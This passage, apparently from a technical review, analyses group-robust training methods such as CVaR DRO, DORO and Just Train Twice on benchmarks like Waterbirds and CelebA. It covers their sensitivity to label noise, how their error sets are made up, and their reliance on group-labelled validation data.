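The background-only classifier for Waterbirds is wrong on 5% of examples, so its CVaR error at α = 0.2 is 25%. Setting α to the smallest group's share, 1.2%, is worse because every classifier with an error rate above 1.2% then has a CVaR error of 100%. Someone choosing between trained models by CVaR error would therefore either pick the one with the best average accuracy or find them tied.

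These results concern the scoring of finished classifiers. Training uses a smooth loss, for which Hu and colleagues needed stronger assumptions. They proved that if the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, at least one robust solution makes the same predictions as the most accurate classifier for that distribution. This holds for common losses such as cross-entropy. Real networks learn from limited data, often with strong regularisation, so the theorem does not imply that CVaR DRO and ERM will produce the same network. It does show that the objective alone, even with enough data and a flexible enough model, does not guarantee a classifier that treats small groups better. They note that robust training can achieve its purpose in regression, where the training loss is usually also the loss that people care about, though it remains very sensitive to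 outliers.

Zhai and colleagues proposed to avoid the equivalence by choosing at random among several classifiers for each prediction. Suppose five classifiers are each right 90% of the time and at most one of them is wrong on any example. A single classifier has a CVaR error of 100% at α = 0.1. With a random choice, no example has an expected error above 20%, so the CVaR error is 20%, although the average accuracy is still 90%. (A majority vote would get every example in this case right, so the case does not show that randomness is the best use of five classifiers.)

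### Discarding the highest losses

In *DORO* (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested whether outliers make these objectives perform badly. They trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. CVaR DRO and the χ² method did worse than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then trained an ERM model, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated both steps four times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both robust methods became stable and accurate. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, the robust methods deteriorated sharply and ERM hardly changed.

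The experiment with flipped labels is the stronger evidence because the researchers knew which labels were wrong. Removing the fifth of the data with the highest loss also removes difficult examples that are correctly labelled, and these may include members of small groups.

DORO removes suspected outliers during training. In each batch, it sorts the examples by loss, discards the fraction ε with the highest losses, and applies the CVaR or χ² objective to the rest. In the ten-example case, ε = 0.1 removes the mislabelled example, and all the weight goes to the minority example. This works only if outliers have higher losses than minority examples. If the minority example had the higher loss, DORO would discard it and train on the mislabelled one.

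The next table shows the results for the CVaR version, in per cent with 95% confidence intervals. The worst group is one of 16 overlapping groups in CelebA, one of 16 in CivilComments, and one of four in COMPAS.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.83 ± 0.18 | 68.22 ± 0.30 | 69.11 ± 0.05 |
| CelebA | 53.94 ± 2.02 | 66.44 ± 2.34 | 72.17 ± 3.14 |
| CivilComments | 64.62 ± 2.48 | 63.90 ± 4.42 | 68.00 ± 2.10 |

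DORO improves on CVaR DRO by nearly six points on CelebA. On CivilComments the intervals overlap, and on COMPAS the gain over ERM is only 0.3 points. DORO also made training on CelebA steadier, though still less steady than with ERM. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs was 21.5 points for CVaR DRO, 16.8 with DORO and 8.6 for ERM. The researchers used group labels on the validation set to choose the epoch and the values of α and ε, and they found no satisfactory way to do without these labels.

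The chosen values of α and ε don't fit the theory well. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, but DORO did best with α = 0.25. At that α, CVaR bounds the group's loss only up to a factor of about 31. The best ε was 0.5%, which Zhai and colleagues suggest is close to the dataset's real rate of outliers. Discarding that many examples could remove more than half of the smallest group if its members had the highest losses.

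They did prove a bound on the worst group's loss on clean data. It is the larger of two terms: three times the DORO objective, and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

where σ² limits the average squared loss. If the smallest group and the outliers each make up 1% of the data, this term is about 30σ, so the guarantee says little in the case where it would be most useful. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the DORO algorithm has no proof of convergence, and that its way of discarding examples can fail even at estimating a mean.

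### Just Train Twice

JTT also uses a model's failures to find examples that need more weight, but it collects them once, from a separate model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an *identification model* on the training set with ERM for T epochs.
2. Collect the *error set* E, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Make a new training set with λ_up copies of each example in E and one copy of every other example.
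4. Train a new model on this set with ERM.

The first training run minimises the ordinary average loss, but stops after T epochs. If f_id is the resulting identification model, the error set and the objective of the second run are

$$E=\{(x_i,y_i): f_{\text{id}}(x_i)\neq y_i\}$$

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\quad\text{where}\quad w_i=\lambda_{\text{up}}\ \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E,\ \text{and}\ w_i=1\ \text{otherwise}$$

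JTT is the same as ERM if λ_up = 1 or the error set is empty. T therefore has to be small enough that the first run still misclassifies some training examples. A large network trained too long fits every example, which leaves nothing to upweight in the second run.

JTT makes use of a weakness of ERM networks with strong penalties or early stopping, which often misclassify much of the worst group even in the training data. They are poor classifiers for small groups, but their mistakes show where those groups are. Liu and colleagues chose these settings:

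| Dataset | T (epochs) | λ_up | Learning rate | ℓ2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 0.00002 | none |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

Waterbirds needs many more epochs because its training set is small. Both runs use the same type of network and mostly the same settings, although a simpler optimiser in the first run helped on the text datasets. The researchers chose all settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, so JTT still needs group labels for validation, though not for training. They tried only T = 1 and T = 2 on the datasets other than Waterbirds, and only λ_up = 4, 5 and 6 on the text datasets. The values chosen for text were the largest they tried, so larger ones might have worked better.

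The extra copies make the second run slower. Based on Liu and colleagues' figures, the error set contains about 260 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images. With a hundred copies of each, the new training set has about 30,500 images, more than six times the original number, and about 85% of them are copies. The CelebA training set grows by a factor of about five.

If the ten-example case has two classes and uses the cross-entropy loss, any loss above 0.69 means a wrong answer, so the identification model misclassifies both the minority example and the mislabelled one. With λ_up = 5, each of these two has 5/18, or 28%, of the total weight, and each ordinary example has 5.6%. Unlike CVaR DRO with α = 0.1, JTT raises the minority example's weight and continues to train on the ordinary examples, but it raises the mislabelled example's weight just as much.

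### Results on four datasets

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with ERM, CVaR DRO, group DRO and Learning from Failure, a method that trains two models side by side and uses the first to set the weights for the second. The first table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Training group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
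| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| JTT | No | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

The second gives average accuracy for the same models.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3 | 95.6 | 82.4 | 92.6 |
| CVaR DRO | 96.0 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 92.5 |
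| Learning from Failure | 91.2 | 85.1 | 80.8 | 92.5 |
| JTT | 93.3 | 88.0 | 78.6 | 91.1 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 92.9 | 81.4 | 88.9 |

JTT has the best worst-group accuracy of the four methods without training group labels on every dataset. Liu and colleagues summarise its performance as closing 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. For each dataset, this is JTT's gain over ERM divided by group DRO's gain:

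| Dataset | JTT's gain | Group DRO's gain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 14.1 | 18.8 | 75% |
| CelebA | 33.9 | 41.7 | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 4.7 | 9.8 | 48% |
| CivilComments | 11.9 | 12.5 | 95% |

The mean of the four shares is 75%. One listing of the conference proceedings includes an abstract of the paper by Liu and colleagues that gives 85%, but the published accuracies don't support that figure. By the same calculation, CVaR DRO closes 21% of the gap on average and Learning from Failure closes 34%.

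The share of the gap that JTT closes varies widely between datasets. JTT closes less than half of the gap on MultiNLI, which is also the dataset on which upweighting groups by their size failed to help. The 95% on CivilComments is less impressive than it seems, because Liu and colleagues note that balancing the toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO there. Group DRO is also a weak upper limit on this dataset, because it used the simplified set of four groups for training.

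JTT's average accuracy is below the best method's by 4.0 points on Waterbirds, 7.6 on CelebA, 3.8 on MultiNLI and 1.5 on CivilComments, a mean gap of 4.2 points. Group DRO's mean gap is 2.8 points. Group DRO beats JTT on both average and worst-group accuracy on every dataset except CivilComments, so anyone who already has group labels for the training data has little reason to prefer JTT.

JTT's gain also depends on which ERM model it is compared with. Liu and colleagues tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy, but on the image datasets they tried only three pairs of learning rate and penalty. Idrissi and colleagues searched much more widely, and their ERM models came within 1.5 points of JTT on both datasets. The experiments differ in other ways, and JTT might also improve with a wider search, but most of its gain on these datasets could be due to limited tuning of ERM. Smaller differences in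 the table are uncertain too. On CelebA, JTT leads Learning from Failure by 3.9 points, which is less than one standard error if blond men are the worst group for both methods and the measurements are independent.

On CelebA, CVaR DRO was 17.2 points more accurate than ERM on the worst group and 13.1 points less accurate on average. On MultiNLI the two performed almost the same. CelebA was the only dataset on which Liu and colleagues tried an α as small as the smallest group's share of the data. On the others they tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and chose 0.2 for Waterbirds and 0.5 for both text datasets. The usual argument that CVaR bounds the worst group's loss therefore does not apply directly to these three datasets, and the results provide little evidence about how a smaller α would perform.

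### A fixed set or a moving one

Liu and colleagues regard the timing of the selection as a key difference between the methods. JTT selects its examples once and keeps them, while CVaR DRO selects again at every step, using the current losses of the model it is training. Once the model learns some of the selected examples, their losses fall, so they drop out of the worst fraction and have no weight. The model may then forget them until they return to that fraction.

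The researchers checked which examples were in the worst fraction during CVaR DRO training. On Waterbirds, its share of waterbirds on land varied from 1% to 10%, and at times it included only about 20% of all such images, whereas JTT's error set includes nearly 90% of them throughout. On CelebA, the worst fraction included 13% of the blond men, compared with about 95% for the error set. This difference has more to do with size than with timing, since the chosen α allows 1,387 examples in the worst fraction, while the error set has roughly 14,000. With batches of 128 images, that α also makes each training step depend almost entirely on one image.

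To isolate the effect of timing, Liu and colleagues modified JTT on Waterbirds. They trained an identification model for 50 epochs and began the second run as usual, but every K epochs they replaced the error set with the second model's current errors. They retuned all the settings for each K.

| Error set | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced every 10 epochs | 89.2 | 77.1 |
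| Replaced every 20 epochs | 86.3 | 72.1 |
| Replaced every 30 epochs | 91.4 | 86.8 |
| Replaced every 50 epochs | 93.1 | 88.6 |
| Fixed (standard JTT) | 93.3 | 86.7 |

The Just Train Twice paper concludes that keeping the error set fixed appears to be critical on Waterbirds, but its table shows harm only when the set is replaced every 10 or 20 epochs. Those schedules lowered worst-group accuracy by 9.6 and 14.6 points, far more than the random selection of test images could explain. Replacing the set every 30 or 50 epochs did no harm. A version that replaces the set has the highest accuracy in the table, 88.6%, although its lead of 1.9 points over standard JTT is only about one standard error. The comparison with standard JTT is also slightly uneven, because the main Waterbirds result used an identification model trained for 60 epochs.

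The number of replacements used to reach the 88.6% is uncertain. Training lasted at most 300 epochs, which allows five useful replacements at K = 50, but the researchers kept the model from the epoch with the best validation score. If that epoch came before the fiftieth, the set never changed and the model was effectively standard JTT.

The experiment also does not closely approximate CVaR DRO. With the enlarged training set, ten epochs are several thousand steps, whereas CVaR DRO makes a new selection at every step. All the versions in the table also keep training on the examples outside the error set, to which CVaR DRO gives no weight. CVaR DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 75.9%, is close to that of the versions with frequent replacement, which fits the idea that a moving selection is the main problem. But the size of the selection and the neglect of the other examples could also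 contribute, and the experiment does not separate these effects. Liu and colleagues list why a fixed set helps as an open question.

### Wrong labels in the error set

JTT is still vulnerable to mislabelled examples even though its selection is fixed, because they also end up in the error set. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that on Waterbirds and CelebA, even 10% wrong labels can impair methods that select examples by their loss.

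A rough calculation for Waterbirds shows how serious this could be. Suppose 10% of the labels in every group are wrong and the identification model uses only the background. Its errors would include about 456 mislabelled images from the two large groups and 216 correctly labelled images from the two small ones. About two thirds of the error set would be mislabelled images, and JTT would repeat each of them up to 100 times.

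Making the identification model more resistant to wrong labels does not stop mislabelled images from being counted as errors, as *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) points out for related two-stage methods. A resistant model predicts the correct class for a mislabelled image, and that prediction disagrees with the image's label.

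Oh and colleagues therefore select examples on which the first model is uncertain, whether or not its answer matches the label. The model may be uncertain about an image of a waterbird on land, but it gives a mislabelled landbird on land a confident answer that contradicts the label. In a simplified linear setting, they proved that wrong labels are no more common among the most uncertain examples than in the data as a whole, but are more common among those with the highest losses. With neural networks, the first model must not memorise wrong labels or become overconfident, so they change its loss function and penalise confidence. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* notes that selecting by uncertainty lowers performance when the labels are clean.

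## What the first model's errors reveal about groups

JTT assumes that, after brief training, the identification model will use the spurious feature but not yet the features that determine the label. On Waterbirds, it would rely on the background before it could recognise the birds, so its errors would fall mostly in the groups where the background doesn't match the bird. Liu and colleagues checked this by looking up the group of every example in the error set.

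### How well the errors find the worst group

For a group g with n_g of the n training examples, they computed three quantities. *Recall* is the fraction of the group that is in the error set E, and *precision* is the fraction of the error set that belongs to the group. *Enrichment* is the group's precision divided by its share of the training data:

$$\text{enrichment}_g=\frac{\text{precision}_g}{n_g/n}=\frac{\text{recall}_g}{|E|/n}$$

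The second form follows from the definitions and is easier to interpret. An enrichment of 5 means the identification model misclassifies members of the group five times as often as training examples overall.

The table gives the results for the group on which ERM is least accurate. The last column follows from the others.

| Dataset | Recall | Precision | Group's share of training data | Enrichment | Error set's share of training data |
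|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | 15.9 | about 5% |
| CelebA | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 10.4 | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 2.2 | about 30% |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 8.6 | about 11% |

On every dataset, the error set contains most of the worst group, but most of the examples in the set come from other groups. This low precision is partly unavoidable because the worst groups are so small. Even if the Waterbirds error set included all 56 waterbirds on land, they would make up only about 22% of it.

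MultiNLI fits the assumption least well. The identification model gets about 30% of the training pairs wrong. Only about 4% of those errors contain a negation word, compared with about 7% of all training pairs, because most pairs with a negation word are contradictions, which the model classifies well. Repeating the error set six times raises the worst group's share of the training data only from 1.0% to about 1.7%. This may be why JTT closed less of the gap to group DRO on MultiNLI than on the other datasets.

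### Inside the Waterbirds error set

A group's share of the error set is its enrichment times its share of the training data. For waterbirds on water, this is 2.40 × 22.0%, or about 53%. The worst group's recall and precision imply an error set of about 257 images, which gives approximate counts for all four groups. The last column shows the training set after JTT makes 100 copies of each error.

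| Group | Share of training data | Enrichment | Share of error set | Images in error set | Share after upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 2.40 | 53% | 136 | 48% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 6.97 | 27% | 69 | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 15.92 | 19% | 49 | 16% |
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 0.02 | 1–2% | 4 | 13% |

More than half of the error set therefore comes from a group in which the background matches the bird. If the assumption held, the model would misclassify the landbirds on water, but it classifies about 115 of the 184 correctly, so it cannot be using the background alone.

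JTT's error set is far from a clean list of minority examples, but upsampling it still makes the data much better balanced and removes most of the background's value as a clue. In the original data, waterbirds make up 85% of the images with a water background and 1.6% of those with a land background. After upsampling, the figures are about 67% and 56%. Waterbirds are then the majority on both backgrounds, so a classifier that used only the background could do no better than predict "waterbird" every time.

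### How much of the effect is label balancing

Waterbirds on water are probably in the error set because only 23% of the training images show a waterbird, and when a prediction is uncertain, the more common label is more likely to be correct. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation for Waterbirds and for CelebA, where 15% of the faces are blond.

On CelebA, blond women make up about 76% of the error set and blond men about 9%, so about 85% of it is blond. With 50 copies of each error, the blond share of the training data rises from 15% to about 72%, well past an even balance. (The published enrichments for the two non-blond groups, 0.32 for men and 0.01 for women, may be the wrong way round. A model that relies on gender should make more mistakes on non-blond women, and ERM does. The four shares also add up to about 100% if the two values are exchanged, but to 99% as printed.)

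On CivilComments, the error set is almost entirely toxic comments. All eight toxic groups have enrichments between 8.48 and 8.58, and the eight non-toxic groups between 0.03 and 0.09. About 11.3% of the training comments are toxic, so their enrichment could reach at most about 8.8, in a set that contained only toxic comments. The identification model must be labeling nearly every comment non-toxic, and its errors hardly depend on which identity a comment mentions.

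ERM's worst group is toxic comments that mention Christians, with an accuracy of 57.4%. This does not match the usual account of the dataset, in which a classifier wrongly treats the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity, because such a classifier would make many mistakes on non-toxic comments. JTT includes six copies of each error in its training data, which raises the toxic share from 11% to about 42% and nearly balances the labels. Label balancing alone does about as well as group DRO on this dataset, which explains why JTT nearly matches group DRO.

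MultiNLI has almost equal numbers of the three labels, so JTT cannot gain much by balancing them. The dataset also has the lowest enrichment and the smallest gain relative to group DRO. The results suggest that JTT finds rare labels more reliably than it finds examples that contradict a spurious correlation, but four datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

### Changing the error set

Liu and colleagues tested which parts of the error set matter by changing it and retraining the second model. When they removed all waterbirds on water from the set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced each example with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy was 86.0%, a difference well within the noise. They concluded that the number of examples from each group matters but the exact examples don't seem to.

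Experiments in their appendix seem to contradict this. There they divided the data into only two parts, according to whether the label matches the spurious attribute. Replacing the matching examples in the Waterbirds error set with random matching examples clearly lowered worst-group accuracy, and replacing the mismatched examples with random mismatched ones lowered it slightly. They took these results as evidence that JTT picks out particularly informative examples.

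The two conclusions are compatible because each part contains two groups of very different sizes. The matching part of the error set has about 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land, but landbirds on land make up 77% of all matching training images. Replacing this part with the same number of random matching images therefore gives about 32 waterbirds on water and 108 landbirds on land, which removes most of the extra weight on waterbirds.

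The next table estimates how each change affects the balance of the upsampled data, assuming 100 copies throughout.

| Error set | Waterbirds among water images | Waterbirds among land images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67% | 56% | 86.7% |
| Examples swapped within each group | 67% | 56% | 86.0% |
| Waterbirds on water removed | 13% | 56% | 80.7% |
| Mismatched examples replaced | 61% | 42% | slightly lower |
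| Matching examples replaced | 38% | 26% | clearly lower |
| Both parts replaced separately | 32% | 16% | low |
| Whole set replaced at random | 85% | 1.6% | low |

Group composition can explain the direction of every result. Removing waterbirds on water reverses the correlation, because most birds on water backgrounds are then landbirds. Replacing the matching examples leaves almost three landbirds for every waterbird on land backgrounds, and the worst group has only 56 different images. The sizes of the effects are harder to explain by composition alone. Removing waterbirds on water leaves that group even more outnumbered, but accuracy falls by only six points, perhaps because the group has 1,057 different images.

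The swap within groups shows that the choice of examples matters little in the larger groups, but it hardly tests this for the worst group, waterbirds on land. The error set contains 49 of the 56 images in that group, so if all 49 replacements are different images, at least 42 of them were already in the set.

On both Waterbirds and CelebA, removing either the matching or the mismatched examples from the error set substantially lowered worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues caution that they kept the settings tuned for the full error set, and that a different number of copies might have worked better for the smaller sets.

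Upweighting all mismatched examples, identified by their true group labels, did worse than JTT, even though it selects exactly the examples that contradict the correlation. Its worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT.

Repeating every mismatched image the same number of times cannot balance the two types of bird on both backgrounds. Balancing them takes about 6 copies of each mismatched image on water and about 62 on land. With 6 copies, waterbirds are still less than 10% of the land images, and with 62, landbirds are more than 90% of the water images. On CelebA, the mismatched examples include about 52 non-blond women for every blond man, so repeating them makes the rare label, blond, even rarer. JTT avoids part of this problem because its first model's errors also include many examples with the rare label from the matching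 group.

### Training the first model too briefly or too long

The number of epochs T determines what the identification model has learned by the time JTT collects its errors. Three hypothetical Waterbirds models show how much the error set can change.

| What the first model does | Size of error set | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "landbird" | 1,113 | 56 | 0 | 1,057 |
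| Uses only the background | 240 | 56 | 184 | 0 |
| Fits every training example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first model has learned only which label is more common, so its error set contains no landbirds on water. The real error set looks like a mixture of the first two, with some examples already learned.

The second error set matches the assumption, but it would not be the best one to repeat 100 times, because waterbirds would then make up only about 5% of the water images and 62% of the land images, reversing the correlation. A better error set helps only if it is repeated a suitable number of times.

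Liu and colleagues varied T from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds. The final model's worst-group accuracy was high for T between 40 and 60 and dropped on both sides of that range. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* that mistakes from a failed first stage carry over into the second, for example when the first model overfits. They did not test this for JTT, but the drop at large T is what one would expect.

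### Does the network learn the spurious feature first?

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, gave conditions under which the groups separate early. They analysed a network with two layers and squared loss, where each input is the sum of a core feature v_c, a spurious feature v_s and noise. At the start of training, the network behaves almost like a linear model, and the contributions of the two features to its output grow in proportion to

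$$\text{core: }\ \|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{spurious: }\ \|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here n_c is the number of examples in class c, n_{c,s} is the number of those with the spurious feature s, and n_{c',s} is the number of examples in the other class with s. The spurious feature therefore has more influence early on if it is strong and much more common in one class than in the other.

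The group sizes in Waterbirds show what this implies for the errors. Let r be the strength of the background relative to the bird, ‖v_s‖²/‖v_c‖². Leaving out noise and a constant term, the output in favour of the correct label is proportional to

- 0.232 − 0.718r for a waterbird on land
- 0.768 − 0.182r for a landbird on water.

The model misclassifies waterbirds on land once r exceeds about 0.32, but landbirds on water only once r exceeds about 4.2. This agrees with the recall of 87.5% for waterbirds on land and about 37% for landbirds on water. The threshold is higher for landbirds because they are so common that the model learns their core feature quickly, and because the water background is a weaker clue than the land background. The simplified formula does not explain why the identification model also misclassifies 13% of the waterbirds on water, although the constant it leaves out could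 favour the common label.

The calculation is only an illustration, because the theorem requires more training examples than input dimensions. Waterbirds has 4,795 images, while a standard ResNet-50 input has about 150,000 values.

Yang and colleagues proved that, slightly later in training, the network's reliance on each feature depends on how noisy the feature is relative to its strength. If the classes are balanced, the minority groups are small and the spurious feature's noise-to-signal ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to the output on majority examples, apart from small error terms. The target output is 1 or −1, so the network relies almost entirely on the spurious feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar result for very wide networks, which learn the spurious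 feature faster than the core feature early in training if the spurious feature is both frequent and stronger.

Neither result guarantees that the errors will identify the minority. Yang and colleagues proved that the groups have different outputs early in training, but an example with an unusual output can still be classified correctly. With r = 1, the formula gives landbirds on water an output of 0.59 and landbirds on land about 1.49, both in favour of the right label. The outputs clearly separate the two groups, but neither group would enter the error set. Yang and colleagues argue that methods based on errors often miss minority examples for this reason and then have to give very large weights to the few they find. Their own method groups examples by the model's outputs instead.

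The assumption can also fail because the network learns both features at the same time. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied artificial data in which the core and spurious features are functions of separate sets of variables, each equal to 1 or −1. One type of function is *parity*, the product of all the variables in the set. Another is the *staircase*, which for three variables is the sign of

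$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$$

Knowing x₁ alone does not help predict the parity of three variables, but it is enough to predict the sign of this staircase correctly 75% of the time. A network can therefore learn part of a staircase function long before it learns the whole function.

Suppose the core and spurious features are both staircases of three variables and agree in 90% of the training data. The first variable of the core feature predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, and the first variable of the spurious feature does so 70% of the time. Since both variables help predict the label, the network can be expected to start learning both. If it used only the first core variable, it would misclassify 25% of the examples in both the majority and the minority, so the minority would not be overrepresented in the error set.

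Qiu and colleagues observed such simultaneous learning even when the spurious staircase was simpler than the core one, with 7 variables instead of 14. They report a counterexample in which methods that depend on early learning of the spurious feature, including JTT, can fail completely. They consider staircases more representative of real data than parities because the learning curves for staircases look more like those for real datasets. This makes the failure plausible outside artificial data, although JTT's results on Waterbirds and CelebA show that it does not always occur.

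### Wrong labels and outliers

Even if the network learns the spurious feature first, the error set also contains mislabelled examples. Oh and colleagues measured the effect by flipping a random fraction of the labels in Waterbirds. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of ERM, JTT and their own method, which selects examples by uncertainty.

| Wrong labels | ERM | JTT | Selection by uncertainty |
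|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.7 | 84.6 | 82.8 |
| 10% | 64.8 | 56.5 | 84.2 |
| 20% | 64.9 | 6.0 | 83.2 |
| 30% | 62.9 | 2.7 | 81.8 |

With 10% wrong labels, JTT is worse than ERM. With 30%, its average accuracy is only 10.7%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it must have learned to give the wrong answer. This can happen because JTT copies the identification model's errors. If that model disagrees with every wrong label and JTT makes 100 copies of each error, wrong labels have half the total weight once they make up about 6% of the original data. At 20%, they have about 80% of the weight, and the second model does best by learning the labels in reverse.

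On CelebA, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% without wrong labels to 74.8%, 24.5% and 15.1% at the same three noise levels. At 20% noise the standard deviation was 36 points, so some runs did much worse than others.

The problem also affects later methods that retrain only a network's last layer on its errors. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* tested two of them on Waterbirds. SELF keeps the errors with the highest losses, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 92.8% to 7.6% when 10% of the labels were wrong. RAD upweights all the errors of a strongly regularised model, and its worst-group accuracy fell more gradually, from 91.2% to 79.3% with 10% wrong labels and 19.5% with 30%.

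With 30% of the labels wrong, RAD kept its accuracy at 86.9% when each label was first replaced with the majority label among the most similar examples. With no wrong labels, this step lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, even though it could erase correct labels in small groups. However, the network that measured similarity had learned from clean labels, which made the correction easier than it would often be in practice.

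These experiments used artificial noise, but Oh and colleagues also tried a version of the idea on Davis, a dataset of naturally noisy measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins. Since JTT itself does not apply to numerical predictions, they repeated the examples with the highest losses. The worst group's mean squared error rose from 0.860 with ERM to 1.196, and the error over all the data rose from 0.268 to 0.299. The worst-group figures varied considerably between runs, but there was no sign of the improvement the method is meant to produce.

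Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, tried to clean JTT's error set in ordinary text data. They measured how far each example's internal representation lay from its class average, accounting for the class's spread, and removed the misclassified outliers before upweighting. Their two datasets were MultiNLI and FEVER, in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

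| Method | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | FEVER, average | FEVER, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9 | 72.0 | 87.8 | 48.6 |
| JTT | 83.0 | 75.5 | 86.8 | 50.5 |
| JTT without outliers | 83.0 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 50.2 |

Removing about 1,800 outliers raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 1.8 points. On FEVER, removing about 2,100 outliers raised average accuracy by 0.6 points but did not help the worst group. That group has only about 60 test examples, and JTT's gain over ERM on this group is smaller than its variation between runs.

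Chen and colleagues also read samples of 100 outliers and 100 other examples from each dataset. On FEVER they found 24 annotation errors among the outliers and one among the others. In one error, a claim that a song came out in 1968 was labelled as supported by evidence that it was a 1998 single. On MultiNLI the counts were 10 and 4, a difference that could be due to chance.

Wrong labels therefore plausibly explain the improvement on FEVER, and less certainly the one on MultiNLI. In both datasets, almost none of the removed outliers belonged to the groups whose accuracy improved most. The outliers came mainly from the "supports" and "entailment" classes, so removing them probably helped by changing the boundaries between classes, not by correcting labels in those groups.

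## The group labels that remain: tuning and the choice of groups

JTT trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues chose its settings and stopping time by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires a group label for every validation example. They note that this takes less work than labelling the training data, because the validation sets are two to ten times smaller. Waterbirds still requires group labels for 1,199 validation images, and somebody must first decide which groups to label.

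### Tuning for average accuracy

To test how much the results depend on these labels, Liu and colleagues also tuned three methods for average validation accuracy, which can be measured without group labels. The table shows the worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
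|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Without group labels on the validation set, JTT's worst-group accuracy falls by 24.2 points on Waterbirds and 40.5 on CelebA. All three methods then do worse than plain ERM tuned for the worst group, which reached 72.6% and 47.2%. JTT does about as well as the ERM models that Sagawa and colleagues trained with standard settings (60.0% and 41.1%), so almost all of its advantage on these two datasets depends on the validation labels.

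Repeating the error set usually lowers average accuracy, so tuning for the average favours settings that behave like ERM. On Waterbirds, JTT's average accuracy was 93.3%, compared with 97.3% for ERM. Such settings are easy to find because JTT becomes ERM if it makes only one copy of each error or if a long first run leaves no errors. Liu and colleagues also found that tuning for the average typically led to weaker ℓ2 penalties and longer training, the conditions under which large networks memorise small groups.

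### How many labelled examples the tuning needs

Labelling would take little work if tuning needed only a few labelled examples, so Liu and colleagues tuned JTT again with smaller validation sets. The last two columns of the next table give the worst-group test accuracies they obtained. The columns before them give two estimates for each Waterbirds validation set. The first is the number of waterbirds on land it contains. The second is the standard error, in points, of the accuracy measured on that group for a model whose true accuracy there is 86.7%.

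| Share of validation set | Waterbirds images | Waterbirds on land | Standard error | JTT on Waterbirds | JTT on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,199 | 133 | 2.9 | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| 1/5 | 240 | 27 | 6.5 | 84.0 | 81.1 |
| 1/10 | 119 | 13 | 9.4 | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| 1/20 | 60 | 7 | 13 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

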